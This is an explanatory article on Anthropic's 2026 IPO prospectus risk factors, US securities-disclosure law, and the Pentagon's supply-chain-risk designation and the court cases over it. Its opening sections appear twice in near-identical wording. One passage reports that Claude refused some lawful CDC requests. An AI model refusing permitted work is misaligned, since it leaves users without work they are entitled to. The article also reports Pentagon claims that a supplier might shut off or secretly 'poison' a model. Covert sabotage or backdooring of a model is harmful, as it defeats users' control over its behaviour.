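# Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration and the Pentagon as a risk factor in its IPO

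## The share offering and what a risk factor is

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and its executives have talked about the dangers of advanced AI ever since. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

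On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An S-1 is the registration statement a company must file before an IPO, and it contains the prospectus, the document investors read before they buy. Submitting a confidential draft lets the SEC's staff ask for changes before rivals and reporters can read it. The announcement was two short paragraphs and gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic published it under Rule 135, which lets a company give limited notice of a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) pointed out the same day that what Anthropic had told the SEC about the risks of investing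 was still secret.

Some details of Anthropic's prospectus came out before the full document was public. In August, Gizmodo followed up a CNBC report about investor meetings in San Francisco and how the prospectus would treat the public backlash against AI. By 2 October, Reuters had seen the prospectus and quoted its warnings about the US government, in a story Business Standard ran in India as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The whole document became public on 26 October. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said it had applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. It left the price range and number of shares blank, as companies usually do at that stage, but the sums under discussion were large enough for PBS News to headline its story *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

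The "Risk Factors" section starts on page 26. It takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May, and the contents page allots 38 pages to risk factors. The same section takes up 57 pages in the prospectus of Cerebras, which makes AI chips.

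Many pages of Anthropic's S-1 concern its conflict with the Trump administration. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models and later lifted them. Anthropic sued over the designation. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, and a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation in September. By the time the S-1 came out, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court for a rehearing.

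### What the SEC requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on non-financial information in company filings, calls for a risk section that discusses the "material factors" that make an investment in the company or the offering speculative or risky. Each risk needs its own subheading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company or the shares. The rule discourages risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the filing. Anthropic's section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

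Item 105 does not require a company to say how likely a risk is, whether 1% or 60%, and almost none do. The SEC's staff also tend to object when a company softens a risk factor with reassurance, such as "although we believe our relations with regulators are good." The finished text is therefore one-sided by design, describing bad outcomes without the company's view of how likely they are.

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important or, as the Court also put it, that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, so an unlikely event can still be material if it would be bad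 enough.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Deccan Chronicle. Accountants often use 5% as a first rule of thumb for whether a misstatement in the accounts matters, though the SEC's staff have warned since 1999 against relying on it alone. If the dispute with the Pentagon threatened only government contracts, one could argue that it was too small to need much space. The case for materiality depends on the risk that commercial customers will leave because the government has, or that a further order will take a product off the market. These losses are less certain than the loss of the government contracts, which has already happened, but they could be much larger.

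### Why companies list too much

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed so as not to be misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. In 1983 the Supreme Court described an issuer's liability as "virtually absolute", even for innocent mistakes.

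A Section 11 claim is much easier to bring than an ordinary securities fraud claim, which requires a shareholder to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. A Section 11 plaintiff generally does not even have to show that they read the prospectus. A company can also be liable under Section 11 for failing to mention a required subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court contrasted this with the main anti-fraud rule, under which it held that a pure omission, meaning silence that makes no other statement misleading, cannot support a claim.

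Damages are roughly the fall in the share price. Suppose an investor buys at an offering price of $100, and the shares are worth $70 when the investor sues. The claim is for $30 a share, or $3 billion across 100 million shares, minus any part of the fall that the company can prove had another cause. By comparison, adding a paragraph to the prospectus takes a lawyer a few hours and might lead to an awkward headline.

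The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave public companies some protection for predictions. Its safe harbour shields a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and accompanies it with meaningful cautionary language, or if the plaintiff cannot show that the company knew it was false. But the Act expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. The reasoning is that a company selling shares for the first time has a strong incentive to be optimistic and no public record for investors to check its forecasts against.

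A company in Anthropic's position can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". If a prospectus sets specific warnings beside an optimistic statement, a court may find that the statement could not have misled a reasonable investor. In one of the leading cases, investors who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sued because the prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the claim because the same prospectus had described in detail why the casino might fail to do so. The judges added that a blanket disclaimer would not have been enough, because warnings had to address the particular prediction.

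So lawyers have a strong reason to include risks, a reason to describe them specifically, and hardly any reason to leave one out. No investor can win damages because a prospectus listed a risk that never came to pass. In 1976 the Supreme Court warned that too low a standard of materiality might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections in 2020 by replacing "most significant factors" in Item 105 with "material factors" and requiring a summary for sections longer than 15 pages. Judging by the page counts of 2026, these changes did not shorten the sections much.

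Risk factor lists are so inclusive that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied Anthropic's in September, before outsiders could read the real one. The parody's first risk factor offered no guarantee that the company's products would not bring down civilization. In the real S-1, Anthropic similarly warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a passage that Nolan quotes. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the subject important enough to cover, but it is not a forecast that the catastrophe will happen or an admission of fault. The same caution applies to the pages on the Pentagon. A risk's presence on the list is weak evidence of its size. The facts the company states when describing the risk are better evidence, because Section 11 applies to those as well, and the company could be sued if one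 were false.

### When "could" is misleading

A risk factor can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has considered this problem twice in recent years.

The first case involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In early 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private profile data from Google+, its social network, to outside developers for about three years. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and senior executives decided not to disclose the bug. Alphabet's risk factors warned that privacy and security failures could damage its reputation, and its next two quarterly reports told investors that those risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the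 bug that October, and the share price fell. In *In re Alphabet* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had a plausible claim, because a warning that treats a risk as wholly hypothetical can mislead a reasonable investor when the risk has already "come to fruition". Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

*In re Facebook* (2023) extended this principle. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that third parties might misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. When it filed the report, it had known for about a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users. Facebook argued that the business harm it had warned about had not yet occurred. The majority rejected this argument because presenting misuse that had already happened as only a possibility could be misleading, even while the size of the damage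 was unknown. One judge dissented on this point, reading the passages as warnings about business harm, which had not yet occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument in November 2024, but then dismissed the case without deciding it.

That leaves the law unsettled nationally. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, took nearly the opposite view in 2015, reasoning that risk factors are about the future and nobody should read them as a report on the present. Both Ninth Circuit decisions also came at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. Both were fraud cases, in which the plaintiffs would eventually have had to prove a guilty state of mind, which Section 11 does not require. A company going public from San Francisco, inside the Ninth Circuit, therefore has good reason to write its risk factors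 as if the strict rule applies.

This explains the wording of the sentence in Anthropic's S-1 that attracted the most attention. The company wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, citing Politico). "Have attracted" states as fact that the criticism has occurred, so nobody could later complain, as in *Alphabet*, that the company had presented it as hypothetical. "May continue to attract" warns that there may be more.

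Another sentence, which Stanciuc takes from Axios, is more guarded. In it, Anthropic wrote that the political environment and its own positions on AI "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It wrote "could" even though by October it had already been through a presidential order, a national security designation and a set of export restrictions. This probably doesn't repeat Facebook's mistake, for two reasons. The first is that courts read a prospectus as a whole, and Anthropic describes those events elsewhere in it. The version Reuters saw, as reported by Business Standard, covers the February order, the designation, and the June restrictions on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The second is that "disproportionate" is a judgement about the government's motives, and the courts had split on those. The district court had found retaliation,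 while the appeals panel had let the designation stand. Anthropic could safely say that politicians had criticised it. But if it had said in a document subject to Section 11 that the government had punished it for its opinions, it would have been stating as fact something it was still trying to prove.

A third phrase seems to me more open to challenge than either of these. Eight months after the government first acted, Anthropic said that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions.

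## The share offering and what a risk factor is

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and its executives have talked about the dangers of advanced AI ever since. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

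On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for a planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). An S-1 is the registration statement a company must file before an IPO, and it contains the prospectus that investors read before they buy. Submitting a draft confidentially lets the SEC's staff ask for changes before rivals and reporters can read it. The announcement was two short paragraphs and gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic published it under Rule 135, which lets a company give bare notice of a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell. MLex pointed out the same day, in *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026), that what Anthropic had told the SEC about the risks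 of investing would stay secret for the time being.

Parts of the prospectus were reported before it was published. In August Gizmodo asked Anthropic about a CNBC report on investor meetings in San Francisco and on the contents of the prospectus. By 2 October Reuters had seen the document and quoted its warnings about the US government, in a story that ran in India as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The whole prospectus became public on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company has applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. It leaves the price range and the number of shares blank, as is usual at that stage, but the title of PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) indicates the expected scale.

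The "Risk Factors" section starts on page 26. It takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, a Fortune article by Nolan (2026). Risk factors take up 38 pages of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, filed in May, and 57 pages of the prospectus from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips.

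Some of Anthropic's risk factors concern its conflict with the Trump administration. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, which it later lifted. Anthropic sued over the designation. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation in September. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case by the time the S-1 came out.

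### What the SEC requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of the non-financial information that companies must put in their filings, governs the content of a risk section. It requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in the company or the offering speculative or risky. Each risk needs its own subheading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company or the shares. The rule discourages including risks that could apply to any company, and those that are included must go at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Anthropic's risk section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

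Item 105 does not require companies to say whether a risk has a 1% or a 60% chance of coming true, and almost none do. The SEC's staff also tend to object when a company softens a risk factor with reassurance ("although we believe our relations with regulators are good..."), so the finished text deliberately emphasizes bad outcomes.

The Supreme Court gave "material" its legal meaning in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important or, in the Court's other formulation, that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. For events that may or may not happen, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the event's probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can still be material if it would be bad enough.

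Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a fair example. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), another reprint of Reuters' work. Accountants often start with 5% as a rule of thumb for whether a misstatement matters, though the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. If Anthropic stood to lose only its government business, one could argue that the dispute was too small to need much space. The case for materiality depends on less certain but potentially much larger losses from commercial customers leaving because the government has, or from a further order that takes a product off the market.

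### Why companies list too much

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. In 1983 the Supreme Court described an issuer's liability as "virtually absolute", even for innocent mistakes.

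A Section 11 claim is much easier to bring than an ordinary securities fraud claim, which requires a shareholder to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless about it. A Section 11 plaintiff generally does not need to have read the prospectus. A company can also be liable under Section 11 for failing to mention a required subject at all. The Supreme Court contrasted Section 11 with the main anti-fraud rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It held that a pure omission, meaning silence that makes no other statement misleading, cannot support a claim for misleading statements under the anti-fraud rule.

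Damages are roughly the fall in the share price. Suppose, hypothetically, that an investor buys shares at an offering price of $100 and they are worth $70 when the investor sues. The claim is for $30 a share, less any part of the fall that the company can prove had another cause. Across 100 million shares, that comes to up to $3 billion. By comparison, adding a paragraph to the prospectus takes a few hours of a lawyer's time and might lead to an awkward headline.

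The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies some protection when they make predictions. Its safe harbour covers a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and accompanies it with meaningful cautionary language, or if the plaintiff cannot show that the company knew it was false. But the Act expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. The usual justification is that a company selling shares for the first time has no public record against which investors can check its forecasts, and it has good reason to be optimistic.

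A company in Anthropic's position is left with an older doctrine, developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution". If a prospectus pairs an optimistic statement with specific warnings, a court may find that the statement could not have misled a reasonable investor. In one of the leading cases, investors who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sued because the prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the claim because the same prospectus had explained in detail why the casino might not earn enough. The judges added that a blanket disclaimer would not have been sufficient, because warnings had to address the particular prediction.

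Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include risks, a reason to be specific about them, and little reason to omit any, because no investor can win damages over a listed risk that never came to pass. In 1976 the Supreme Court warned that too low a standard of materiality might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections in 2020 by replacing "most significant factors" in Item 105 with "material factors" and requiring a summary for sections longer than 15 pages. Judging by page counts in 2026, these changes had little effect.

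Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in September before the public could read Anthropic's S-1, jokes about how inclusive risk factors are. It is a parody prospectus in which the company's first risk factor is that it cannot guarantee its products will not bring down civilization. In the real S-1, in a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the subject important enough to cover. It is not a forecast that the catastrophe will happen or an admission of fault, and the same caution applies to the pages on the Pentagon. The presence of a risk on the list is weak evidence about its size. The facts that the company states while describing the risk are better evidence, because a false one would expose the company to a Section 11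 suit.

### When "could" is misleading

A risk factor can mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has dealt with this problem twice in recent years.

The first case involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In early 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private profile data from Google+, its social network, to outside developers for about three years. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny, and senior executives decided not to disclose the bug. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which warned that privacy and security failures could damage its reputation. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October 2018, and the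 share price fell. In *In re Alphabet* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had a plausible claim because a warning that treats a risk as wholly hypothetical can mislead a reasonable investor when the risk has already "come to fruition". Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

*In re Facebook* (2023) took this a step further. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that third parties might misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users. Facebook argued that the harm to its business had not yet occurred when it filed the report. The majority thought that presenting the misuse as a mere prospect could still mislead if it had already happened, even while the size of the damage was unknown. One judge dissented on this point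 and read the passages as warnings about harm to the business, which still lay in the future. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard argument in November 2024, and then dismissed the case without deciding it.

That leaves the law unsettled nationally. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, took nearly the opposite view in 2015, reasoning that risk factors are inherently about the future and nobody should read them as a report on the present. Both Ninth Circuit decisions also came at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. Both were fraud cases, in which the plaintiffs would eventually have had to prove a guilty state of mind, which Section 11 does not require. A company going public from San Francisco, inside the Ninth Circuit, therefore has good reason to write its risk factors as if the strict rule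 applies.

This explains the wording of a much-quoted sentence in Anthropic's S-1. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, quotes the company as writing that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". By writing "have attracted", Anthropic avoids the *Alphabet* problem, because it states as fact that the criticism has occurred and nobody could later complain that it had presented the criticism as hypothetical. The words "may continue to attract" are the warning about the future.

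Another sentence, which Stanciuc takes from Axios, is more guarded. It says that the political environment and Anthropic's own positions on AI "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic wrote "could" even though by October it had already been through a presidential order, a national security designation and a set of export restrictions. This probably doesn't repeat Facebook's mistake, because courts read a prospectus as a whole, and Business Standard reported that the version Reuters saw described those events one by one elsewhere. Besides, "disproportionate" is a judgement about how the government had treated the company, and the courts had not settled that dispute. The district court had found retaliation, while the appeals panel had let the designation stand. Anthropic could safely say that politicians had criticised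 it, but saying in a registration statement that the government had punished it for its opinions would have presented as settled a claim it was still litigating.

A third phrase is more open to legal challenge than either of these. More than seven months after the February order, Anthropic was still saying that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the order and the designation. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, "may" would be misleading if the company already knew of material losses by then. Google's bug had been secret, but this dispute was widely reported, so a shareholder could hardly claim to have been unaware of it. Shareholders could more plausibly say they didn't know about cancelled contracts and stalled negotiations, which the company can see but most investors cannot.

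### Boilerplate and specific warnings

Companies routinely warn that changes in government policy could hurt them, as SpaceX did in its IPO filing (Reuters, carried by Deccan Chronicle). Such warnings can be boilerplate or specific to the company. *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), a Washington Technology analysis for government contractors, separates the boilerplate in SpaceX's filing, such as the risk that an agency cancels a contract, from the disclosures that only SpaceX would need to make.

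SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing, describes the company's relations with Washington mostly in boilerplate. SpaceX warned that its business could suffer if it failed to "maintain important relationships with U.S. government agencies", and that the climate for regulation and contracts might depend on which party held the presidency or Congress. Boeing could use nearly the same wording. The passage mentions no dispute, date or named official. The risk is still large, since about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from federal agencies.

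Anthropic has far less government revenue to lose than SpaceX, and it warned much more pointedly that officials might single it out. SpaceX warned that changes in immigration law could make it harder to hire foreign engineers, which any technology company might say. Anthropic warned, in Stanciuc's summary of Politico's report, that the government might treat it worse in visa decisions for its staff. SpaceX also wrote that its leading position in rocket launches could bring closer attention under competition law, a risk for any dominant firm. Anthropic wrote that it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position might not, and used the phrase "disproportionately or selectively targeted", which Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) reproduces from Axios.

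The "have, and may" construction does not by itself show that a warning is specific. SpaceX used it too, writing that it had "in the past been, and may in the future become" subject to launch investigations by the aviation regulator. SpaceX also opened its risk section with a disclaimer that any past events it mentioned were only examples, and that readers should not take them as a statement about which risks had or had not already occurred. This looks like an attempt to head off an *Alphabet* claim, but a court might well give the disclaimer little weight, for the reason the Philadelphia judges gave in the casino case.

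The warning in SpaceX's filing that most resembles Anthropic's is about Brazil. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations of Brazilian law by the social network X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and the only link between them was Musk. SpaceX cited the episode and its date, and warned that governments might do the same again because of things its directors, officers or shareholders had done elsewhere. It also told investors that some customers might stay away because they saw the company as "closely aligned with the U.S. government or military", which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's worry about its home government.

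## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation and the court cases

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship until late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which opens with 17 pages of mostly uncontested facts. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

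### Two limits and an ultimatum

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with its models. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would attack targets with no human in control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

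In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. Such surveillance would be lawful, so limiting Claude to lawful purposes would not prevent it.

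On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, who attended and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

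Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering questions about staff pensions.

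The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off access within about a week. The SEC, which would later review Anthropic's S-1, told its staff to take Claude off its website.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here." A day or two later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by early September. (Lin dates the order to 5 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.)

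### What the law means by a supply-chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes that define supply-chain risk in similar but not identical ways. Under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, it is the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy on it, shut it down or degrade it. Congress passed this law because it worried that foreign powers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers.

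Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. It also covers many more products.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
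| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology generally, including software and cloud services |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Warning to the supplier | No special procedure for advance notice | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
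| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

A designation under either statute lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from the supplier. The Pentagon can also tell its contractors not to use the supplier as a subcontractor or build its product into what they deliver to the department. Neither statute covers a contractor's unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded this in California and did not defend the part of Hegseth's post that banned all commercial activity with Anthropic.

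Other agencies are also free to decide for themselves. The government can issue an exclusion order covering all agencies under a separate procedure in the 2018 Act, but the law firm Wiley reported in the spring, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, that it had not issued one against Anthropic. Civilian agencies stayed away from Claude because of the president's post.

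The Pentagon could have ended the contract or let it run out, and in the California case nobody disputed its right to choose its own AI suppliers. Amodei had offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic would have lost a customer, but it could have bid again later, and other contractors could have kept using Claude in products they sold to the Pentagon. A designation prevents both, and it is also an official finding that the company endangers national security. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described section 4713 as rarely used and contrasted it with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

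### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon starts from the principle that the armed forces, not their suppliers, decide how to carry out lawful operations. Many people who dislike the designation would agree with that. The second part of the Pentagon's argument is that the customer has to trust the supplier to some extent, because nobody can fully inspect what a large AI model will do and the supplier trains each new version.

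That is true of every AI company, so the Pentagon needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. The district court found Michael's reasons in his memo and two later declarations. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans, which Michael described as seeking an "approval role" in operations. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The company had also taken the dispute to the press in what he called an "increasingly hostile manner". He concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that it therefore met the definition of a supply-chain risk.

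Some of these claims were undercut during the litigation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael warned of a mid-operation shutdown in a declaration on 17 March but did not repeat the warning in his next one, a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that it was now worried Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

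The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Still, the episode shows how a supplier's training choices can stop a government user from doing something lawful, even if no one at the company decides to interfere. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon tests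 every new model before installing it and decides when to install it. How well that answers Thayer depends on how good the tests are, and the government offered no evidence that they were inadequate.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic had three main complaints, and it could win on any one of them.

The most prominent was retaliation. The First Amendment protects speech on matters of public concern, and the government may not punish a company for it. Amodei had spoken publicly about the limits of military AI in a January essay, a February interview with The New York Times and the statement of 26 February. The president and Hegseth then attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric while imposing penalties severe enough to frighten most companies into silence.

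Anthropic also argued that the government had denied it due process. The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If the Pentagon had asked first, the company could have explained that it could not switch Claude off.

Finally, Anthropic argued that the supply-chain risk label did not fit its conduct. It read both statutes as targeting saboteurs and spies who act in secret. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow and had put those limits in the contract.

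The government responded to the retaliation claim by saying it had acted because Anthropic refused to agree to a term, not because of the company's public statements. This is the main factual disagreement in both cases, and timing can't settle it, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day, 9 March, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

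Lin applied a two-stage test to the free speech claim. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. On this point she relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had written of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had tied the rise in Anthropic's risk level to its dealings with the press in his memo. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the term quietly.

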